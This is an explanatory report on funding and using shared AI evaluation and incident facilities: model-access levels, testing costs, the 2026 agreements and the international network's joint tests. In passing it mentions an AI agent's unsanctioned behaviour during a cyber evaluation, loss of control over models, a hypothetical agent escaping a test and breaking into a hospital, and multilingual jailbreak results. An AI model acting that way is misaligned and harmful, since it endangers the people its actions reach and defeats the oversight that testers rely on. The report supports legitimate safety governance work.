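# Funding and use of shared AI evaluation and incident facilities under international agreements

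## What a shared facility is and how states pay for one

A shared facility is a laboratory, centre, stock, data network or on-call team that several states pay for, or may use, under common rules. States have run such facilities for decades in particle physics, nuclear monitoring and military transport. In artificial intelligence (AI), they have mostly worked alone. Since 2023 a number of governments have set up AI institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* names similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Agreements made in 2026 call for joint testing and a line for governments to warn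 each other of serious AI incidents.

A facility's enabling agreement is the treaty, memorandum, declaration or law that authorises it. The agreement may not come with money, and even a funded project still needs a site, staff and users. An AI evaluation facility also needs models to test. Private companies own most of the leading models, so a government that wants to test one before release has to get it from them.

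### What an evaluation facility contains

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation infrastructure as the computing that runs the tests, the tools for running and scoring them, test datasets and benchmarks, access to the models, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep all of this available over time. A government facility that tests for weapons-related abilities also needs staff with security clearance.

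*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and permission to retrain the model on the evaluators' own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to what happens inside the model while it runs. Retraining a model or examining its internals can reveal an ability that questioning alone would miss. The paper suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

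Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

Signing a joint-testing treaty does not in itself give governments access to AI models, which still requires a developer's consent or a law that compels it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to leading systems remains at the developer's discretion. CAISI gets its models through voluntary agreements, the latest of them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Voluntary access can be extensive. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US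 early access to AI models*, reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But developers can also choose which governments get access. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 over cybersecurity fears, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express.

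Secure computing has to protect the developer's model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and hide the evaluators' tests so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe an ideal they call double-blindness, in which evaluators cannot access the weights and developers cannot see which tests the evaluators run. They consider secure infrastructure of this general kind possible but say that current practice falls short of it.

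A shared facility's cost depends heavily on its design. The facility may own little hardware if evaluators work through a controlled connection to the developer's servers, but it needs powerful computers and guarded rooms if it runs the model itself. CAISI will run its new tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

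Security also has to contain the model itself. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October 2026 it then described the security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

Running a published test is cheap by comparison. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives average costs from $13 per run on its cheapest benchmark to over $450 on its most expensive. The team skipped one expensive model on that last benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight such benchmarks. These figures cover only the fees developers charge for use of their models. They exclude the cost of specialists to design unpublished tests, such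 as tests of whether a model can help with a pathogen, and of repeat runs when something breaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists many possible problems, including software faults that appear only after hours of running and model updates during an evaluation that invalidate the earlier results.

A good part of a shared facility's money is likely to go on staff. AISI had roughly 100 employees in the spring of 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Governments find such people hard to hire. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector. A shared facility must also settle whose security clearances it accepts, since one member may not trust another's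 vetting.

### What an incident facility contains

An incident facility needs a notification line, analysts to assess the notifications, and responders who can act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a comparable system for nuclear emergencies. According to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency System*, the agency exchanges official notifications, assesses how an emergency may develop, informs the public, coordinates other agencies and provides assistance if a state requests it. It keeps trained staff on call instead of a full crew at work all year, and can switch to round-the-clock working. Older slides by Buglova, in *Emergency Preparedness and Response Programmes*, list the on-call staff as an emergency response manager, a logistics officer, and one specialist each in radiation safety, nuclear installations and nuclear security.

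The analysts' job is less settled for AI than the nuclear one because there is no agreed measure of how bad an AI incident is. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that uses eight criteria to sort reports into three outcomes: escalate (states must coordinate), alert (share information or offer support) or discard. Some events, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model, escalate at once even if nobody has been harmed. The team applied the procedure to ten incidents, which produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. It worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyber attack, but less well for harm that builds up from millions of small interactions. Ten cases picked by the procedure's designers are a weak test, but they show how much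 a line depends on definitions that its members would have to agree in advance.

Incident responders are the part of a shared facility that AI most lacks. In cybersecurity, the most similar field, *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (2026) divides responders' work into detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. It adds that shared methods let less experienced states carry out plans they could not have written alone. But the developer of a hosted AI model, or the company whose servers it runs on, is usually best able to contain it. An international team might therefore spend much of its time advising and reaching the right company.

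States could also settle for less than a full facility. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers government forums, industry consortia, and an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, where firms in the industry would pool reports of attacks and near misses. Any of these would provide a communication channel and perhaps some analysts, but no response team.

### From signature to first use

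Seven steps lie between an agreement and a facility in use.

| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling agreement | Governments settle the purpose, the members and the rules of use | The text commits them only to talk, or names no facility |
| Entry into force | The required states ratify or otherwise consent | One required state holds out, or a new government loses interest |
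| Budget | Members or a lead state commit money | A legislature refuses, or each state waits for the others to pay |
| Host-state agreement | The owners and the host country settle tax, liability, access and immunity | They cannot agree who pays for damage or who may enter |
| Construction | Contractors build and equip the site | Costs overrun, or suppliers cannot export the equipment |
| Staffing | The facility hires, clears and trains people | Pay is too low, or members reject each other's clearances |
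| First use | A user asks, and whoever controls the model or the site lets the team in | Nobody asks, or the answer is no |

Not every project passes through all seven stages. A non-binding memorandum can take effect on signature, and a team on call may need no new building. The order can also change. States built a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests without waiting for the treaty behind it to enter into force. The United States and Russia signed an agreement for a joint missile-warning centre but never built it.

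AI projects already illustrate the early steps. In November 2026 the British and Norwegian ministers for AI agreed to "explore collaboration" on subjects including testing and evaluation. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two countries are expected to share best practices and stay in contact, which they can do without a shared laboratory, and the statement does not create one. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would bring developers and outside evaluators together and coordinate their tests. Its plan started with feedback, research and workshops, and left the search for funding until just before the consortium's founding. That order is natural for academics, who have to persuade people before they can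 ask them for money, but it postpones the question of funding, which is the one most likely to make the project fail.

CAISI shows how uncertain the budget step can be even inside one country. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. A bill to put the centre on a permanent legal footing would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the July 2026 hearing that the centre needed closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount and withdrawn it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would require, FedScoop reports. A dozen states negotiating the budget of a new institute should expect a long argument, given that estimates within one legislature for an existing institute differ by a factor of five.

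### Who contributes, and in what form

States pay for shared facilities in three main ways. One is the assessed contribution, which each member owes under a fixed formula, often tied to the size of its economy. A member with a 5 per cent share of a 40 million budget owes 2 million. Members have to agree on the formula first. Assessed contributions then give managers a predictable income, although members can pay late or withhold their share in a dispute.

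A voluntary contribution is a payment that a state or private donor chooses to make, often for one purpose. It can arrive quickly and needs no cost-sharing formula. But the donor can stop giving, and money tied to a new building or a favourite project may not cover running costs such as night staffing.

An in-kind contribution supplies equipment, staff, land or computing instead of cash. Such contributions are common in AI because a few companies hold what testers need. The examples so far are national. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to support a British biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Nvidia has pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British academic laboratories, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million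 in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

Gifts like these save money, but their stated values deserve some caution because a company sets the price of its own credits, and credits can't be used to pay salaries. The type of gift also affects how much control the facility has over its resources. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. This is an obvious weakness for a laboratory that tests models made by the companies that supply its credits. A facility could reduce it by keeping enough cash to continue testing for a year if a supplier pulled out.

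Contributions of any form have to cover both construction, which is paid for once, and running costs, which recur every year. Running costs include salaries, electricity, maintenance, security and new tests as the old ones become too easy. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million per financial year, besides priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Britain plans to spend £100 million on setting up its AI Biosecurity Lab, which equals about eighteen months of AISI's funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026. Governments that agree to split the cost of construction but leave running costs for later may well be postponing the larger expense.

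### Standing facility or per-use contract

States can use a facility without owning it. A standing facility is staffed and funded all year, however much it is used. Under a per-use contract, users pay a supplier for each test, mission or hour. Some states buy military airlift this way, by the flight hour. A per-use contract may also include a retainer, a fixed fee that obliges the supplier to respond when called.

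Which is cheaper depends mostly on how often the users call. Let F be the fixed yearly cost of a standing facility and c the extra cost of each use. Let R be the yearly retainer under a contract and p the price of each use. For n uses a year, the standing facility costs F + cn and the contract costs R + pn. The standing facility is cheaper when

n > (F − R) / (p − c).

This assumes that F is larger than R and p is larger than c, since owning a facility usually costs more up front and less per use than a contract. If a contractor charged no more per use than the extra cost of each use at the facility, the contract would be cheaper at any volume.

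In an invented example, a standing evaluation facility costs 30 million a year plus 0.2 million per evaluation, while a contractor charges an annual retainer of 5 million plus 1.2 million per evaluation. The two cost the same at (30 − 5) / (1.2 − 0.2), or 25 evaluations a year.

| Evaluations a year | Standing facility | Per-use contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 million (3.2 million each) | 17 million (1.7 million each) |
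| 25 | 35 million (1.4 million each) | 35 million (1.4 million each) |
| 40 | 38 million (0.95 million each) | 53 million (1.33 million each) |

The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. It doubles to 50 if the facility's own cost per evaluation rises from 0.2 million to 0.7 million. F should also include construction. A building that cost 100 million and lasts ten years adds 10 million a year to F, which raises the original break-even point from 25 to 35.

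On the same figures, states save money by sharing. Suppose five states each need six evaluations a year. Separate contracts would cost each state 12.2 million, or 61 million in all. One joint contract for 30 evaluations would cost 41 million, and one shared standing facility 36 million. Of the 25 million saved by using the shared facility, 20 million comes from paying one retainer instead of five and 5 million from owning the facility.

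If all five states want the same six models tested, however, they need six evaluations in total instead of 30. The joint contract then costs 12.2 million and the standing facility 31.2 million. States willing to trust one another's results have much less need for a standing facility. This seems especially relevant to AI, where most governments worry about the same handful of models.

Real counts are hard to put into the formula. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that AISI's report drew on evaluations of over 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. Dividing AISI's £66 million by 15 gives £4.4 million per model, but that figure is misleading because the budget also pays for research and one model may go through many tests. A contractor also might not be available when needed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that rising test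 costs are squeezing small academic groups and have favoured private firms with capital. With few suppliers, p could be high, and a supplier might also be working for the developer whose model it is testing.

The formula does not work at all for emergencies. A state that calls for help during an attack needs the team to arrive within hours, and several states may call on the same day. A contract therefore has to guarantee capacity, which raises the retainer towards the cost of a standing team.

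### Why a facility may see little use

A facility may be used rarely because nobody needs it. Its members may have built their own laboratories, or they may get the same information free from results that others publish. In that case, a per-use contract would have been cheaper, and the sensible response is to shrink the facility or close it.

Low use can also mean that the rules keep out people who want to use the facility. Fees may be too high, eligibility too narrow, or the developer's conditions unacceptable to a member's lawyers. For an incident line, the obstacle may be the definition of an incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. If governments used that definition for an international line, a serious theft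 could go unreported. Closing such a facility for lack of demand would be a mistake, because changing the rules might bring in users at little cost.

Some shared facilities are reserves, which their owners expect to lie idle. An international stock of uranium exists in case a country's normal supply of reactor fuel fails, and no state has drawn on it. A reserve works more like insurance, so it makes more sense to compare its yearly cost with the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that loss in a given year, than to calculate its cost per use. For AI incidents, both the size of the loss and its likelihood are guesses at present.

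Usage statistics alone cannot separate these cases. If the facility keeps records of enquiries, refusals and abandoned applications, these can distinguish blocked demand from absent demand by showing whether people tried to use it. For a reserve, drills provide better evidence. The IAEA's emergency responders must complete annual training, and its centre regularly runs full exercises that simulate dealings with member states. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes emergency exercises with AI scenarios among its criteria for judging incident response, along with a written plan, arrangements between agencies and reviews after the event. Members of an AI incident facility could test a team that had not yet had a call in much the same way, by ringing it unannounced at night and timing the reply.

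## What the AI agreements of 2026 promise and what they fund

Between July and November 2026, governments made five agreements on advanced AI that deal with testing, incidents or both. China and 37 other states signed a treaty founding a new organisation in Shanghai. The leaders of 20 states and the European Commission jointly called for control of frontier models, the most capable ones. The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes, and nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Only the treaty has a publicly known financing clause, and testing models is not one of the new organisation's main functions.

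| Agreement | Facility | Money | Host | Rules of use | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation, 16 July | A council and a secretariat; no laboratory or response team among the main functions | Members' annual contributions | China (Shanghai) | Civilian purposes only; the council may admit observers | Treaty that states must ratify or accept |
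| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | None; UN members to "explore" an institution | None | None | None | Not binding |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue, 25 September | A line between the two governments, plus meetings | None announced | None announced | No threshold or form of notice announced | Summit outcome in a White House fact sheet |
| UK–Canada partnership, 13 October | None new; the two existing AI institutes | None announced | Each country hosts its own institute | Sensitive reports go through intelligence-alliance channels | Political agreement |
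| Paris Declaration, 9 November | A public repository of test methods and findings | None named | None named | Open to the public; sensitive findings stay out | Political declaration |

Some of the promises with a blank in the money column could start with little or no new funding. Two governments can run an incident line with officials they already employ, and an online repository is cheap to start. But a laboratory that tests models for other countries would need a budget before it could hire anyone.

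### A treaty that obliges its members to pay

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. The total later reached 38.

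Signing a treaty of this kind usually leaves a state free to stay out until it ratifies. China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China the first country to ratify and said it would work to get the organisation running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement therefore had no ratifications, even from WAICO's host country, for almost four months after the signing ceremony.

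Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's official copy and records who has joined.

It is less clear when the treaty itself takes effect. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 for both the agreement and the Russian decree, but the date may well apply only to the decree. Russia's acceptance would bring the whole treaty into force only if it completed the required number of consents, and China had become the first to ratify just 20 days earlier.

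According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, Article 9 of the agreement contains the financing rules, and members owe annual contributions to the budget. Article 17 lets a member withdraw with at least a year's notice, but the member must still pay its contributions in full. This arrangement is closer to the assessed contributions of older organisations than to a donor fund. Magliveras raises the possibility that some members will seriously consider withdrawing.

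How members divide the bill matters as much as the duty to pay it. If the budget were, hypothetically, 38 million, an equal split among the 38 signatories would cost each of them 1 million, as much for Dominica as for China. A formula based on the size of each economy would charge small members less, but China would pay most of the bill and probably gain considerable influence over how the organisation spends the money. Under either formula, slow ratification would also concentrate the cost on fewer members, since a state that has signed but not ratified would not normally owe anything yet.

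None of this money is earmarked for testing, according to public descriptions. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI. Guo emphasised practical cooperation and training for developing countries. The agreement also limits WAICO's work to civilian purposes, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. This might rule out some tests of military or weapons-related abilities, depending on how members interpret "civilian purposes".

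WAICO could still acquire a laboratory later. Its council makes the decisions and may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Members might therefore create a testing body without negotiating a second treaty. That body could download and test any model whose developer publishes the weights. Testing closed American models would be much harder, because the United States is not a member and the developers would have to agree.

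### Promises to test

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models comes closer to shared testing. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get "trusted evaluation". They also ask United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

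Most countries have no AI institute of their own, so the Call's request for evaluation for countries in every region is in effect a request for a shared facility. The Call does not specify who would provide the facility or pay for it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the Call is not binding and creates no agency, threshold or testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of these later. Each country that wants to enforce "mandatory" testing also needs its own law.

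Sources disagree about how many countries signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names, including the president of the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so 20 states signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps by counting Finland twice. Stanciuc also notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, which matters more than the exact count. Without the United States and China, the signatories have little direct control over the companies that build most of the leading models, beyond setting conditions for sales in their own markets.

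Britain and Canada chose a smaller arrangement that uses what they already have. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, Canada contributes its research strengths and Britain contributes its testing experience. The two governments first agreed in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. They now promise regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will work on common security standards. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

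The announcement mentions no new money, so each institute would presumably pay its share from its existing budget, in effect as an in-kind contribution. One advantage is that both institutes already have staff and premises, which removes several of the steps at which a new facility can fail. The two countries also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and intend to use its channels for sensitive reporting. Because they already exchange secrets, they have less to settle about clearances than 38 states that have never shared a laboratory would.

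Model access could still delay a coordinated evaluation. If a developer has given only Britain's institute access to a model, Canadian staff would need the developer's permission to work on it. A staff exchange may be the easiest solution, since a Canadian evaluator seconded to London could work under the British institute's existing terms, if those terms allow it.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November comes closest to creating a new shared facility for evaluation. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The repository could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

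A repository like this could save governments some duplicate tests, and a country with no institute could read about a model it couldn't test. But a lot of valuable material would have to stay out. A finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen is sensitive, and institutes will want to keep their newest tests secret. The repository is therefore best suited to methods, older tests and general results, and governments would still need a private way to exchange the rest.

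The repository also needs someone to run it. Results from different institutes are comparable only if the institutes record which version of a model they tested, what tools it could use and how many attempts it had. An editor has to chase missing details and correct mistakes every year, and the signatories do not say who will do this. They recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which national AI institutes run joint tests, has a role in making methods and results easier to compare. The network would be a natural host for the repository, but the declaration does not assign it the job or provide money for the work.

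The companies kept considerable discretion over access to their models. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that now gives two governments access to its models could keep this promise without giving a third access. The AI institute of a smaller signatory could cite the declaration when requesting access, but it could hardly insist.

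The list of signatories still improves on the Call's in one respect, because it includes Britain, France and Japan, which were all absent in September. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone also signed in Paris. The companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which control models that governments want to test. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the official list, and neither were the governments of the United States, China and India. Germany, Spain and Australia had signed the Call but did not sign in Paris, so the two texts do not have a common membership that could readily split the costs.

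### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have made their own arrangement for emergencies. The White House announced it on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the fact sheet describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, whose next meeting was due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

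The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement of 26 September used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). This difference is harmless in itself, but the same officials will need a shared understanding of the word "incident", and a misunderstanding there could be more serious.

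Such a channel depends on people in both countries, inside and outside government. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company first has to notice the break-in and trace it to its own agent. It then has to tell the American government, where an official must decide whether the event is serious enough to report to China. That official needs to know whom to call and how much to reveal. In Beijing, somebody has to take the call, judge whether it is credible and reach the hospital. The hospital's technicians may then have questions that only the company can answer, and those have to go back along the same route. The White House announcement covers little beyond the link between the two governments. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what notification each side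 would give.

A threshold is hard to set because a low one will flood the line with minor break-ins until officials stop paying attention, while a high one may delay the first message until after the damage. Gomez and colleagues' procedure for sorting incidents would be one place to start. Some cases will be awkward under any threshold. The theft of a model's weights is clearly serious, but American officials who suspected a Chinese group would be reluctant to call Beijing to report it.

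Governments face a similar conflict over what to include in a notice. A hospital under attack would want to know which weakness the agent exploited, what it was trying to do and how to shut it out, but these details also reveal something about the model's abilities and about holes that other attackers could use. The governments could agree on a short first message that gives the time, the systems affected, whether the event is still going on and whether it was intended, and leave technical details to a second call between specialists. Agreeing on this form in advance would cost little and probably save hours.

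Staffing is affordable too. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for some leave. With one technical officer and one interpreter always on duty, each country would need about ten people. It would be cheaper to put specialists on call and use an operations room that is already staffed overnight. Neither option needs a treaty budget, but each government has to assign the job to a specific office, and the announcement as reported does not name one.

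### What companies have to tell their governments

A government can warn others about an AI incident only if it knows about it. Most early signs appear in private companies' logs or test results, and officials may learn of them late or never. A channel between governments does not give officials access to this information, so it needs domestic reporting duties that define what must be reported, set a deadline and name an office to receive the reports.

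Existing duties can leave large gaps. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it results in death or bodily injury, which may be long after a warning would have been most useful. The Paris Declaration is broader, as its signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This wording could cover a theft before anybody has used the stolen model.

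The declaration's wording is much weaker on what anyone must do. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and they call rapid alert systems essential. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Whether to create a joint alert centre is therefore still a question for study. The signatories favour building on existing cybersecurity arrangements, which would avoid some of the cost of a new centre and reach staff who are already on call at night.

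Companies have reasons to delay reporting an incident even when they have a duty to report it. An early admission can bring lawsuits, frighten customers or expose trade secrets, especially if the company's government may forward the report to a rival power. Legislators would have to decide what the receiving office may share abroad and whether a prompt report can be used against the company in court. The Paris signatories partly address this by recognising that legal frameworks should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They make a firmer commitment to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, which could reveal a concealed incident, though probably not within hours.

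The United States and China signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration, so they have agreed on a line but have no common promise about what companies should report. The Paris group has discussed reporting in some detail but has not decided whether it needs a line. Britain and Canada partly link the two groups because they signed in Paris and can exchange sensitive reports with the United States through the Five Eyes, but China has no equivalent route.

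### Whether a thin channel is worth having

There is a reasonable case for setting up the US–China channel before solving any of this. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". As the comparison suggests, its main attraction is that one side could explain an event before the other draws its own conclusions. In the hospital example, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers and take it for an operation by the American state. In a quick call, the US could explain that a company had lost control of an agent and was trying to stop it. Even a call with few technical details might prevent retaliation.

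A basic line is also easy to improve. Officials who have spoken in a minor case know each other's names and working hours, and they can add a threshold or a standard form once they have seen what goes wrong. If the two governments tried to settle every definition first, they might have no line when they needed one. The line would cost perhaps a few salaries on each side, so it would not have to prevent many misunderstandings to justify the expense.

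A state that had attacked deliberately could also call the hotline and claim it was an accident, so the receiving government would want evidence, such as the agent's logs or proof that the company had shut it down. Only the company can supply that evidence quickly. Without reporting duties, a hotline would be most useful for incidents that both governments can already see, and of little use for those that a developer has noticed but not disclosed.

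## Joint testing by national AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Paris signatories mentioned, has run joint tests since 2024 without a laboratory of its own. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in late 2025. Britain is coordinating it in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network has published three joint tests, the latest in July 2025.

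### What the members share

The network appears to have no common budget, secretariat staff or computers. AISI's public accounts of its work in 2026 mention none of these, though they describe meetings, written guidance and articles by individual institutes. The $11 million announced at the network's launch was for research on synthetic content (text, images, sound and video made by AI), not for testing. Britain presumably coordinates the network using AISI's own employees.

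The members run the joint tests on in-kind contributions. For the February 2025 test, Australia drew on researchers from a university institute, the national science agency's data unit and three other organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Other institutes contributed translators, native speakers to check answers, or computing. The meetings probably cost little, since members have held them alongside large research conferences, in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026.

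In San Diego the members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they write it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and report the uncertainty of their results. They did not agree on how flexible a standard report should be, or on which findings evaluators should hold back. By the Seoul meeting they had completed their first guidance document, which covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings, ways to get the best performance out of a model, and record-keeping, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

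Individual institutes addressed some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for things like weapons-related test data and new ways of defeating safeguards. When money, staff and model access are short, France's institute recommends asking which decision a test could change, running a light version, and going deeper only if that version finds something. This advice is useful to most of the network because few members could test every new model in depth.

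### The three joint tests

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the language strand | Two models on fraud and data leaks, two on cybersecurity; names withheld |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests in five categories; a cybersecurity strand | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking exercises |
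| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 in the fraud and leaks strand |
| Leads | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Who ran models | The three leads | The three leads and Australia | The two leads, Australia, the EU AI Office, France and South Korea |

The three lead institutes ran the pilot as a rehearsal, choosing benchmarks they knew were too easy because they wanted to see whether their results would match. Their first results differed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score for the model was 89.9 per cent and the American one was 96.4 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much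 room the model had for its reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

The gap on the reading benchmark had a different cause. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. No team had made a mistake, but the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. A minister who saw only the scores could easily think the institutes had tested different models. Governments that want to rely on one another's results therefore need to know how hard each institute tried to get a good performance. The pilot is good evidence for this, even though its benchmarks were trivial.

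The language test checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Singapore's institute ran them on both models using Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Native speakers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English.

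Some individual results were weaker than the averages. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model's acceptability rate in English was about 14 per cent below its rate in its best non-English language.

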